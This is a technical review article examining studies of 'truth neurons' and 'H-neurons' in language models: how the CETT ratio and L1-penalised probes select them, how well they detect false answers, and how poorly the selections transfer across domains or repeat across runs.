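In the formulas, a neuron's activation at "Sydney" is the one the model computes after reading that token, so it can only affect what comes next. If the answer is a single token, the activation is measured too late to show what caused the answer, although the same neuron may also have been active earlier. Derogar Odolou and colleagues instead measure neurons at the last token of the prompt, to see whether a false answer is predictable before the model has written any of it.

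### A neuron's share of its layer's output

A neuron with a high activation can still add little to the residual stream if its output vector is short. Gao and colleagues therefore measure the size of the neuron's contribution, using a ratio called CETT.

The ratio comes from work on making models faster. *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to estimate how much a model would lose by skipping its weakest neurons. The ratio, named "cumulative errors of tail truncation" (CETT), is the length of the sum of those neurons' contributions divided by the length of the layer's whole output. In LLaMA-2 7B, skipping about 70% of the neurons gave a CETT of only 0.2 and lowered benchmark performance by about 1%.

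Gao and colleagues apply the same ratio to one neuron at a time. For neuron j in a layer of n neurons,

CETT_j = ‖z_j w_j‖ / ‖z_1 w_1 + … + z_n w_n‖,

where z is a neuron's activation, w is its output vector and the double bars mean the length of a vector. A layer with two neurons shows how the ratio behaves:

| Case | Neuron 1 adds | Neuron 2 adds | Layer's output | CETT of neuron 1 | CETT of neuron 2 |
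|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Neuron 1 reversed | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Neuron 2 quieter | (2, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | 0.970 | 0.243 |
| Neurons opposed | (3, 0) | (−2, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 |

At the starting point, the layer's output has a length of √8, or 2.83, so each neuron scores 2/2.83 = 0.707. Gao and colleagues describe this ratio as the fraction of the information flow that comes from one neuron, but the two scores add up to 1.41. When the neurons oppose each other, both scores exceed 1.

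Reversing neuron 1's output changes neither neuron's score. If (2, 0) pushes the model towards "Canberra" and (−2, 0) pushes it away, CETT gives both the same score. A neuron's score can also rise when its own output hasn't changed, as happens to neuron 1 when neuron 2 becomes inactive. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so one inactive neuron hardly affects the others' scores, but the length of the layer's whole output can still differ between easy and hard questions, which also affects the scores.

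*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) uses a different formula instead of this ratio. It multiplies the activation by the length of the output vector, which keeps the sign, and doesn't divide by the layer's output. It also expands the abbreviation differently, as "Contribution Estimation Through Token-level Traits". With an output vector of (1, 0), the reversed neuron would score −2 under this formula instead of 0.707. The two formulas could therefore select different neurons from the same activations.

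### Which examples count as false

Gao and colleagues average each neuron's CETT over the answer tokens, and separately over all the other tokens. Each of the 2,000 responses therefore gives two training examples, and each example contains one number for every neuron in the model. The labels are:

| | Answer tokens | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 0 |

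Only the answer tokens of false answers count as positive, so there are 1,000 positive examples and 3,000 negative ones. The other tokens are there to exclude neurons that are active throughout a response, for example because they handle grammar.

The formula printed in the paper reverses the rule in the table. It gives a 1 to the answer tokens of correct responses and a 0 to those of false ones, so it would select neurons that are active on correct answers. The surrounding text and the notes to the code that Gao and colleagues released both match the table, so the formula is almost certainly a misprint.

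Even with a corrected formula, the rule can select neurons that respond to any factual claim. Gao and colleagues write that including correct answers among the negatives keeps these neurons out, but it only makes their selection less likely. Half of the examples from answer tokens are positive, while none of the 2,000 from other tokens are, so a neuron that is active on every answer, true or false, helps the classifier rule out those 2,000. Another neuron can then separate false answers from correct ones, and both may end up with positive weights.

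The code also has a simpler mode that compares only false answers with correct ones. Gao and colleagues recommend it to anyone who just wants the most accurate detector. This fits the idea that the classifier in the paper is partly distinguishing answers from other text.

### Why most of the weights are zero

The classifier is a logistic regression, the same kind of probe described earlier, with one weight per neuron. There are hundreds of thousands of neurons and only 4,000 examples, so countless combinations of weights would fit the training data perfectly. The L1 penalty narrows the choice by charging for every bit of weight. Training minimises

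prediction error + λ × (|v_1| + |v_2| + … + |v_n|),

where v_j is the weight of neuron j and λ sets the price.

Suppose λ is 1, so each unit of weight adds 1 to the penalty. Giving neuron A a little weight would reduce the prediction error by only 0.4 per unit, so its weight stays at exactly zero. Neuron B reduces the error by 3 per unit at first, so its weight grows until the next small increase would add as much to the penalty as it takes off the error. Most neurons, like A, carry a little information about the label, but not enough to offset the penalty for any weight.

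The more common L2 penalty grows with the square of each weight, so small weights add very little to it. A weight of 0.01 on neuron A would add 0.0001 to the penalty and reduce the prediction loss by about 0.004, so A would keep a small weight, as would nearly every other neuron. According to the notes to the code, an L2 classifier is typically 1–3% more accurate than an L1 classifier, so the neurons that L1 leaves off its short list still hold some useful signal.

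A neuron can also get a zero weight because it carries nearly the same information as another neuron. Once B has its weight, adding a near-copy of B reduces the error very little.

The penalty also favours neurons with large CETT scores. Suppose one neuron's score doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 on false answers, and another's doubles from 0.001 to 0.002. The second neuron needs ten times the weight to have the same effect on the prediction, so its penalty is ten times as large. Statisticians often rescale the inputs to avoid this. Gao and colleagues don't mention doing so, and their method may therefore miss neurons that are equally informative but contribute less to their layer.

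They then keep the neurons with positive weights, whose larger contributions make the classifier more likely to predict a false answer. Earlier in the paper, they describe keeping all neurons with non-zero weights, and Cavus and colleagues do this in their replication. That version also includes neurons with negative weights, which count as evidence against a false answer. Some of these may be the closest this method can get to finding truth neurons, though others may just be more active on non-answer tokens.

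### The price of the penalty

The higher λ is, the fewer neurons remain. Gao and colleagues try several values and choose the one that maximizes the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They want to include as many H-neurons as possible while leaving out neurons that the model needs for other things.

With made-up numbers, a small set of neurons might detect false answers with 76% accuracy, and the model might score 70% on TriviaQA with those neurons suppressed, for a total of 146. A larger set might detect false answers with 80% accuracy, but the model might score only 65% with that set suppressed, for a total of 145. The small set would be chosen even though it detects false answers less accurately.

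If suppressing H-neurons leaves TriviaQA performance largely intact, that is partly because of how the researchers chose them. The truth-neuron study has the opposite bias, because Li and colleagues adjusted their threshold until suppression noticeably changed performance. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from these results that the model needs truth neurons but not H-neurons.

### How well the neurons detect false answers

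For the test, the model answers each question once, and Gao and colleagues take equal numbers of correct and false answers, so guessing would score 50%. The test is harder than the training because it includes questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. As a comparison, they train a second classifier on equally many randomly chosen neurons. These are the results on TriviaQA:

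| Model | H-neurons per thousand neurons | Accuracy with H-neurons | Accuracy with random neurons | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4% | 61.7% | 16.7 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 81.0% | 61.1% | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9% | 62.0% | 14.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6% | 65.2% | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7% | 68.4% | 14.3 |

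The sets contain only about 35 neurons in Gemma-3-4B and about nine of the 458,752 in Llama-3.1-8B. Those nine neurons can classify 70% of answers correctly. In every model, the chosen neurons beat the random ones by at least 14 points. The classifiers also did better than random neurons on most of the other question sets the researchers tried.

Still, random neurons do surprisingly well. In Llama-3.3-70B, at most a few dozen of them reach 68.4%, so many parts of the model carry some information about false answers. H-neurons should also be expected to beat random ones, since the method picks them from the whole model for their usefulness in this task. The comparison shows that the selection worked, but not that the neurons detect anything beyond the model's own uncertainty. Testing that would require comparing them with a detector that uses only the probabilities the model gave to its answer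 tokens.

Accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of true and false answers also overstates how useful the detector would be in practice, where false answers are usually the minority. When Derogar Odolou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, about 23% of the answers they could label as true or false were false. Out of 1,000 such answers, a detector that classifies 80% of each kind correctly would flag 184 of the 230 false answers but also 154 of the 770 true ones, so nearly half of its warnings would be false alarms.

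Other teams have found the same kind of signal. Vaddi and Vaddi used their signed score to train and test classifiers on TriviaQA in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and got AUROCs between 0.805 and 0.902. Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and found nine neurons, or 0.026 per thousand, with an AUROC of 0.811.

The detection result held up in the replication by Cavus and colleagues, but they didn't improve on it. They say their result exceeds the original one, but they compare different quantities. Their gap of 0.311 is the AUROC minus the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the 0.149 they quote from the original study matches the difference in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons in Gemma-3-4B. A fairer comparison uses their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false answers, which was 71.2%. That is somewhat below the original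 76.9%, though they used about a quarter as many neurons and graded answers differently.

### Are H-neurons the opposite of truth neurons?

The names suggest two halves of one mechanism, with some neurons for truth and others for falsehood. The searches themselves have little in common:

| | Truth neurons | H-neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Model's task | choose option A or B | answer in its own words |
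| Questions used for selection | those the model answers correctly | those it always gets right or always gets wrong |
| What the score measures | effect on the probability of each option | size of the neuron's contribution relative to its layer's output |
| Direction of the effect | kept | lost |
| Selection | each unit on its own, with thresholds and a t-test | all neurons together, in one regression |
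| Units searched | attention and feed-forward | feed-forward only |

Li and colleagues look for neurons that push a model towards the right option, while Gao and colleagues look for neurons that are unusually active when a free-form answer is wrong. The exact opposite of a truth neuron would consistently push towards the incorrect option. An H-neuron doesn't have to do that, because CETT doesn't measure which way a neuron pushes.

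The same neuron could even be both a truth neuron and an H-neuron. A hypothetical "doubt neuron" would lower the probability of an answer when something about it looks wrong. In the two-option task, it would lower the probability of "Sydney", which favors "Canberra", so it would get a positive score as a truth neuron. When the model answers freely, the neuron would be most active on false answers, because they contain the most for it to respond to, but it would be too weak to prevent them. The classifier would then give it a positive weight, which would make it an H-neuron as well.

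Many truth neurons may also be useless for detecting false answers. Suppose a neuron pushes the model toward the correct option equally strongly on every question the model gets right. The truth-neuron search discards the questions the model gets wrong, so this neuron would pass every step. But if it is just as active on the discarded questions, its activity doesn't help distinguish true answers from false ones, and giving it weight in the regression wouldn't improve the predictions.

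No published study seems to have compared truth neurons and H-neurons in one model. Derogar Odolou and colleagues describe both methods and note that they are resource-intensive, because the truth-neuron search needs repeated gradient computations and the H-neuron detector needs another language model to mark the answer in each new response. They don't check whether the methods pick the same neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi mention that integrated gradients might select different neurons from the ones they found, but they don't test this.

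Llama-3.1-8B would be the obvious model to start with, since both original studies searched it. One found 37 truth neurons, some of which may be attention units, and the other found about nine H-neurons. If both sets were drawn at random from the model's feed-forward neurons, the chance of them sharing any neuron would be below 1 in 1,000. A single shared neuron would therefore be interesting, though both methods favour neurons with large effects, which makes some overlap more likely. Researchers could learn more by scoring each set with the other method, to see whether the H-neurons push towards false options and whether the truth neurons' activity differs between correct and false free-form answers.

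## Does the signal carry over from one subject to another?

Neurons chosen on one set of questions are usually still somewhat useful for tracking truth on another set, and they often keep most of their usefulness when the new questions have the same format. Most studies changed the subject and the format together, so nobody has yet shown how much a change of subject alone reduces that usefulness.

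Researchers can test neurons on new questions from the same dataset, on a new but similar dataset, or on a new field. Only the last directly tests whether the signal carries over between subjects. The answer format can also change. A model might answer in its own words, choose a letter, or label a sentence as positive or negative.

### Truth neurons outside TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues chose their truth neurons using only TruthfulQA, then suppressed them while the models answered questions from TriviaQA and MMLU. TriviaQA supplies only correct answers, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write a tempting false answer to each question and presented the two as options A and B. Random guessing therefore scores 50% on this version of TriviaQA and 25% on MMLU, which has four options.

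| Model | TriviaQA, normal | TriviaQA, suppressed | Change (points) | MMLU, normal | MMLU, suppressed | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.51% | 62.90% | −0.61 | 62.10% | 62.70% | +0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.60% | 55.16% | −3.44 | 51.87% | 44.54% | −7.33 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 60.07% | 59.46% | −0.61 | 50.81% | 28.13% | −22.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.15% | 62.41% | −7.74 | 61.29% | 53.85% | −7.44 |
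| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 63.39% | 52.09% | −11.30 | 45.21% | 44.73% | −0.48 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 59.09% | 49.88% | −9.21 | 58.68% | 55.73% | −2.95 |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the neurons encode truthfulness in general. But general damage to a model would also lower its scores nearly everywhere, and they ran the random-neuron control only on TruthfulQA. Even if they had run it here, random neurons would be a weak comparison, as they were on TruthfulQA.

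The drops in score don't look like the loss of one shared truth mechanism. Mistral-Nemo lost 11 points on TriviaQA and almost nothing on MMLU, while OLMo-2-7B lost almost nothing on TriviaQA and had the largest drop in the table on MMLU. That drop came from units that hardly mattered on TruthfulQA, the benchmark used to choose them, where OLMo-2-7B lost only 1.38 points. Its final MMLU score of 28.13% is close to what a model would get by giving the same letter every time. It's unclear from the published scores whether it did that, stopped replying with a letter, or lost access to facts.

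Li and colleagues report only one overall MMLU score per model, so their results don't show whether the neurons matter as much in law as in chemistry.

All three tests also ask for a letter, and the TriviaQA prompt is almost word for word the TruthfulQA one. Neurons that help a model choose a letter would therefore carry over from one test to the next, whatever the subject. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found roughly this kind of neuron in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The model answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two lettered options. Yavuz picked 12 neurons with a large effect on the correct letter's lead, which is the gap between the two letters' scores before the model turns them into probabilities. Suppressing these neurons cut the lead by 27%, while suppressing 12 random ones had no effect. On ten new questions, suppressing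 the same 12 neurons cut the lead by 24%.

Yavuz then replaced each neuron's activation with the one it had on a different capital question, instead of setting it to zero. The lead hardly changed, even when the other question had the opposite answer letter. The 12 activations were nearly the same on every question. They typically differed from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. A neuron that signalled which option was true would have to behave differently when the answer was A than when it was B. The model needed these neurons to answer, but there was no sign that they carried information about the answer.

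In a second experiment, Yavuz used riddles that require two facts, such as that the hero of *The Lion King* is Simba and that Simba's enemy is Scar. This time, the neurons chosen for a riddle did respond to its content, and they had much weaker effects on other riddles. So when neurons' effects carry over to new questions, it can be a sign that the neurons do something generic. Truth neurons could still be an exception, but Li and colleagues only set them to zero, which isn't enough to show whether they are.

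### An even effect across categories

For each TruthfulQA category with at least 15 questions, Li and colleagues measured how often suppressing the neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer. The rates were fairly similar across categories, which they took as a sign that the neurons are not tied to particular topics.

The main exception was "Confusion: People", in which a model must identify the celebrity who fits a description. Li and colleagues suggest that such knowledge is specific to each person and separate from general truthfulness. However, "Confusion: Places" showed a strong effect, and facts about particular cities and landmarks seem just as specific. Their explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

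This breakdown doesn't test the neurons on a new subject, because every category was used to choose them. The selection also left out neurons that matter in only one small category, so some of the evenness across categories comes from how the neurons were chosen. The researchers could have left out one category at a time, chosen neurons using the rest, and measured the effect on the omitted category.

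### From trivia to biomedicine and invented medicines

H-neuron classifiers give better evidence because Gao and colleagues compared the chosen neurons with random ones on every question set. They trained the classifiers on TriviaQA and applied them unchanged to NQ-Open, BioASQ and a set of questions about things that don't exist, such as "Who manufactures the medicine volor pri octacap?". The table gives the H-neuron classifier's accuracy, with the random-neuron classifier's in brackets.

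| Model | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 71.5% (56.1%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 71.3% (56.8%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.7% (59.7%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.6% (58.5%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% (53.0%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
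| Llama-3.3-70B | 67.2% (58.9%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The H-neuron classifiers averaged 78.8% on TriviaQA, 68.8% on NQ-Open, which also covers general knowledge, and 71.4% on BioASQ, which covers biomedicine. If the subject mattered a lot, the drop from TriviaQA should have been larger on BioASQ than on NQ-Open. This comparison isn't conclusive, because false answers may be easier to spot in BioASQ. A detector that Cavus and colleagues trained on BioASQ itself reached an AUROC of 0.97. They also found that, in Gemma 3 4B, detectors trained on any one of these three sets did better than guessing on the other two.

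The right response to a question about a made-up medicine is to say that one doesn't know it. The scores above 90% on invented entities may therefore mostly show that the classifier can separate answers from refusals, rather than correct answers from false ones. In Mistral-7B, even a classifier using random neurons separated them 80.9% of the time.

Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. Its classifier was right only 43.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing and worse than random neurons, although Gao and colleagues write that H-neurons did better in every model and setting. The classifier uses only about nine neurons, so an odd response in one or two could greatly affect its accuracy. A fixed cut-off may also have hurt it, because activation levels could shift when every question contains a nonsense name. When the researchers moved their classifiers from chat models to the underlying base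 models, they switched to AUROC because activation levels shift between the two.

### Six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi set out to test H-neurons across fields. They used five models and took 1,000 questions from one dataset in each of six domains:

| Domain | Dataset | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | TriviaQA | answer in its own words |
| Law | CaseHOLD | pick the correct legal holding from five options |
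| Finance | FinancialPhraseBank | assign a sentence one of three sentiments |
| Science | ARC-Challenge | answer a school science question with four options |
| Morality | ETHICS | make a two-way moral judgement |
| Code | Devign | decide whether a piece of code has a vulnerability |

An answer counted as a hallucination if it didn't match the one in the dataset. For each model, Vaddi and Vaddi trained a sparse classifier on each domain and tested it on all six. These are the average AUROCs across the five models:

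| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morality | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
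| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The classifier's average score was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Guessing scores 0.5, so the classifier's advantage over guessing fell from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of 78%. Vaddi and Vaddi describe the drop as a loss of about 28% of the classifier's power to discriminate, which is measured from zero. Every model scored lower across domains, with gaps ranging from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini.

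The code classifiers barely worked on code, so they had little to carry over to other domains, and their failure there doesn't show that code uses different neurons. Code isn't responsible for the overall result, because the gap is slightly larger without it, with averages of 0.823 within a domain and 0.590 across domains.

Some individual results rest on little data. The largest test set had 264 examples, and the smallest, for morality in Llama-3.1-8B, had 26. With 26 examples split evenly between right and wrong, a detector no better than chance would score between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of tests. The overall gap is too large and consistent to be luck, which the researchers confirmed by shuffling the domain labels 10,000 times. They also resampled the test data and retrained the classifiers with five random seeds. They don't report how well classifiers built on random neurons carried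 over between subjects, so it isn't clear whether the loss is specific to H-neurons.

### What changed besides the subject

Vaddi and Vaddi use only one dataset per domain, so every change of domain is also a change of dataset, and usually of task. The classifiers carried over best between law and science, at 0.698 and 0.722. In Mistral-7B the figures were 0.873 and 0.845, close to the scores of classifiers trained on the target domain. The researchers suggest this is because both fields rely on structured logical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that these are the only two domains where the model chooses from four or five candidate answers.

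The meaning of "false" also changes between datasets. A wrong answer to a TriviaQA question is an untrue statement about the world. Labelling a neutral sentence about a company's earnings "positive" is a misclassification, and an answer that differs from the ETHICS label is a moral judgement that the dataset's makers reject. A neuron could therefore track factual truth in every field without helping to predict mistakes in sentiment labelling.

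Some classifiers did much worse than guessing. In Nemotron-4B, the one trained on code scored 0.210 on morality, and in Phi-3.5-mini, the one trained on law scored 0.256. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the same neurons predict false answers in one domain and correct answers in another. A simple bias in the answers could also produce these scores.

Suppose a model checks 200 pieces of code and says "yes" to half and "no" to the rest. If 60 of the "yes" answers and 20 of the "no" answers are wrong, a neuron that is active exactly when the model says "yes" will be active on 75% of the wrong answers and 33% of the correct ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. If the model also splits its answers evenly on 200 moral questions, but gets 20 of the "yes" answers and 60 of the "no" answers wrong, the same neuron has an AUROC of 0.29, even though it tracks the model's "yes" answers rather than truth in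 both tasks. The published results don't include how often each model gave each answer, so this explanation remains untested.

Flipping the sign of the 0.210 classifier would give 0.790, so those neurons carry information about moral questions, though they still fail the breadth test. Retraining can make such neurons usable in a detector, and Derogar Odolou and colleagues train classifiers on small sets of neurons using factual questions from outside the original distribution.

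The findings of Gao and colleagues and of Vaddi and Vaddi are compatible because the tasks differ. In TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, a model has to recall a fact and state it briefly in its own words, while most of the six domains involve a different task. The results also partly agree for Mistral-7B, which both teams studied. The TriviaQA classifier from Vaddi and Vaddi scored 0.742 on science and 0.725 on morality, though only 0.576 on law and 0.481 on code.

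Different tasks also normally depend on different feed-forward neurons. *RACE* (2026) ranks units separately for mathematics, code and general text. Among the top 1% in each layer, only about 8.5% of the feed-forward neurons were common to all three, compared with 26% of the attention units. The truth neurons could therefore look more general than H-neurons for reasons unrelated to truth if they include attention units.

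### One field, different kinds of questions

If format matters, classifiers should also fail within a single field when the kind of question changes. The medical study *Readable but Not Controllable* provides this test, with three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B on four question sets. MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE contain multiple-choice exam questions. The other two sets come from PubMedQA, whose questions are based on research abstracts and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". Experts labelled one of these sets, and a program generated the other.

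The researchers trained a detector of false answers on each set and tested it on all four. Averaging their results over the four models gives the following:

| Trained on → tested on | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| same set | 0.77 |
| one PubMedQA set → the other | 0.72 |
| one exam set → the other | 0.61 |
| exam set → PubMedQA set | 0.59 |
| PubMedQA set → exam set | 0.52 |

Classifiers trained on exams and tested on research questions, or the reverse, score 0.55 on average, about the same as the 0.563 that Vaddi and Vaddi found between whole fields. So classifiers can fail this badly even when the field stays the same.

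Results on the exam sets vary widely between models, which the average doesn't show. In two of the medical models, the detectors hardly worked on exam questions to begin with, scoring about 0.6 at best. In Llama-3.1-8B, the detector trained on MedMCQA scored 0.762 on MedQA-USMLE, compared with 0.785 for a detector trained on MedQA-USMLE itself. But the detector trained on expert-labelled PubMedQA dropped from 0.834 on that set to 0.555 and 0.543 on the two exam sets.

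The study's headline scores, from 0.77 to 0.86, look much better because they pool all four datasets. BioMistral answered 61% of the MedMCQA questions wrongly but under 5% of the computer-generated PubMedQA ones, so a detector could do well just by identifying which dataset a question came from. Based on the published counts, a detector using only the dataset and its error rate would score 0.72 for BioMistral (the actual detector scored 0.81), 0.77 for Meditron (0.80), 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA (0.77) and 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B (0.86). The actual detectors clearly beat this baseline only in Llama-3.1-8B and, to some extent, in BioMistral.

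Intervening on the neurons would be another way to compare fields, but in these studies it had almost no effect even in the field used to choose them. When Vaddi and Vaddi suppressed H-neurons in three models, the share of false answers changed by 0.19 percentage points in that field and by 0.01 points in others. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, steering the chosen neurons did no significantly better than the controls in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of those tests had fewer than 50 false answers, so they could have missed a modest effect.

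### Different topics, one kind of question

The opposite experiment keeps the format and varies the topic. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this with single feed-forward neurons. It attaches each possible answer to the question and records every neuron's activation at the last token. If a neuron's activation is 1.3 after "Canberra" and 0.9 after "Sydney", that counts as a vote for "Canberra". The method keeps the neurons whose votes are most often right on one dataset and uses their majority vote to choose answers on another. Because the model never chooses an answer letter, a preference for certain letters can't improve the results.

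The test used Gemma-2-2B and nine multiple-choice datasets covering school science, everyday physics, social situations, stories and dialogues. Neurons chosen on each dataset were tested on the other eight, and all 72 transfers beat guessing. Accuracy averaged 66% with neurons chosen on another dataset and 72% with neurons chosen on the target dataset, compared with 30% for guessing. Neurons chosen on everyday physics reached 69% on the science questions, which have eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. Results were poorest on the dialogue datasets. On one of them, neurons chosen on yes-or-no common-sense questions reached 43%, compared with 65% for neurons chosen on that dataset itself.

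These neurons kept about 86% of their advantage over guessing when tested on another dataset, while Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers kept 22%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different measures and models, but the difference is large.

Another probable reason, besides format, is that Liu and colleagues compare answers to the same question, whereas an H-neuron classifier compares answers to different questions. On the physics questions, their best neuron's activations for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily across the whole dataset, because the neuron's general activation level varied from question to question. Within a question, the correct answer still tended to get the higher activation. A classifier that needs one scale for all questions would lose much of this signal, and would probably lose more when the questions change in length, style or difficulty.

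These results are stronger evidence that the neurons work across subjects than that they track truth. Two of the datasets ask for the most natural continuation of a description, and the correct ending to a made-up scene is plausible rather than true. The neurons may respond to whether an answer fits its question. They do more than identify the answer with the highest model probability, since choosing answers by that probability averaged only 49% on the wider benchmark, compared with 70% for neurons chosen with 30 examples from each dataset.

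### What a clean test would hold fixed

MMLU would be a good benchmark for testing the effect of subject, because its 57 subjects share one format. Researchers could use history questions to choose neurons and train a classifier, then test both unchanged on chemistry. Because some subjects are easier than others, they would compare the result with that of a classifier trained on chemistry. They would also need a second set of history questions from another source. If the history classifier's AUROC fell by 0.05 on the second history set and by 0.07 on chemistry, the change of subject would account for only about 0.02.

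The subjects should have similar error rates, and each letter should be the correct answer equally often among the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Otherwise, a classifier could succeed by detecting difficulty or a letter the model tends to choose. Random neurons from the same layers should be tested the same way, as should a classifier given only the probability the model assigned to its answer.

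A separate test would keep the facts the same and change the format, for example by asking about Australia's capital as an open question, as a choice between two cities and as a statement to mark true or false. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports a similar test using arithmetic problems written as symbols, words or code. When a model failed in one notation, the researchers copied in the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from a matching run in another notation. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. If truth neurons are independent of format, copying their activations from an open question that the model answers correctly should help it answer the two-option version.

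## Are the same neurons picked each time, or is the signal spread over many?

Repeating the search for H-neurons on a new sample of questions gives a partly different list. Careful selection matters a lot for a detector that uses ten or twenty neurons, but with several hundred, randomly drawn neurons do nearly as well as selected ones. Information about false answers therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, and a short list is only one of many that would work.

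### Two neurons with the same information

The L1 penalty used to find H-neurons is one reason the lists change. Suppose neurons A and B are near-copies, so that their scores rise and fall together. To separate false answers from correct ones, the classifier's output has to be 1 higher on a typical false answer. In the first sample of questions, A's score is 0.52 higher on false answers and B's is 0.50 higher. The classifier can reach its target in several ways:

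| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty (sum of weights) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 0 | 1.92 | 3.70 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.96 | 1.92 |

Under L1, the penalty is smallest when the classifier uses A alone, so B gets a weight of zero and drops off the list. Both neurons stay under L2, because sharing the weight gives the smallest penalty. If a second sample reverses the two differences, L1 keeps B and drops A. The two L1 classifiers would do equally well on new questions, although they have no neuron in common.

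Researchers usually measure the similarity of two lists of neurons with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If a model has ten pairs of near-duplicate neurons and each run picks one from each pair at random, two runs would share about five of the fifteen neurons picked by either run, for an index of about 0.33.

### Repeating the search in Gemma

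Cavus and colleagues looked for this problem in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They ran the H-neuron search separately on 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, and applied five diagnostics. Three of these concern the stability of the list, and they ran those only on Gemma:

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
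| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected one | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average Jaccard index between resampled runs | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons also at the top of an L2 ranking | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close relative that the search left out. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many ordinary neurons have one, so the selected neurons may not be unusual in this respect. With 348,160 neurons to choose from, probably at least half of all neurons have one.

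A correlation of 0.7 also isn't enough to make two neurons interchangeable. Suppose a selected neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with the true–false label. A second neuron with a correlation of 0.7 to the first could have a correlation with the label anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97, so it might be useless as a detector. If the two neurons had a correlation of 0.973, the highest in the study, the second neuron's correlation with the label would be between 0.29 and 0.69, so it would have to carry some of the signal. The five diagnostics don't include a direct test, which would be to delete the selected neurons, search again, and see how much the detector's score falls.

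In the resampling test, Cavus and colleagues drew five new training sets from the original one, with repeats allowed, and ran the search on each. An overlap index of 0.47 means that two lists of ten neurons share about six, and 0.69 means that two lists of eight share between six and seven. All three averages fall below 0.7, the researchers' guideline for the minimum that counts as stable. The lists still overlap far more than they would by chance, since two random lists of ten would almost never share any neurons.

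Vaddi and Vaddi got a similar figure when they retrained their classifiers with five random seeds. Across 60 combinations of model, domain and prompting style, the index averaged 0.467 and ranged from 0.351 to 0.640. They reasonably took this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal, but it also means that about a third of a typical list changes between runs.

Agreement was lowest in the comparison with an L2 classifier, where only 3 of the 22 neurons were near the top of both rankings. This would be expected if L1 picks one neuron from each group of near-copies. L2 divides a group's weight among all its members, so none of them ranks high.

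### Different questions, different neurons

The lists also change with the question set. Gemma's TriviaQA list shares four neurons with its BioASQ list and one with its NQ-Open list. The BioASQ and NQ-Open lists share none, so no neuron appears in all three.

Four shared neurons are far more than we would expect by chance. Cavus and colleagues calculate the probability of this overlap as about 2 in 10¹⁷, assuming that every neuron in the model was equally likely to be picked. That figure is too low, since the method tends to pick neurons that contribute a lot to their layer. But even if only 1,000 neurons could have been picked, the chance of sharing four or more would be below one in a million.

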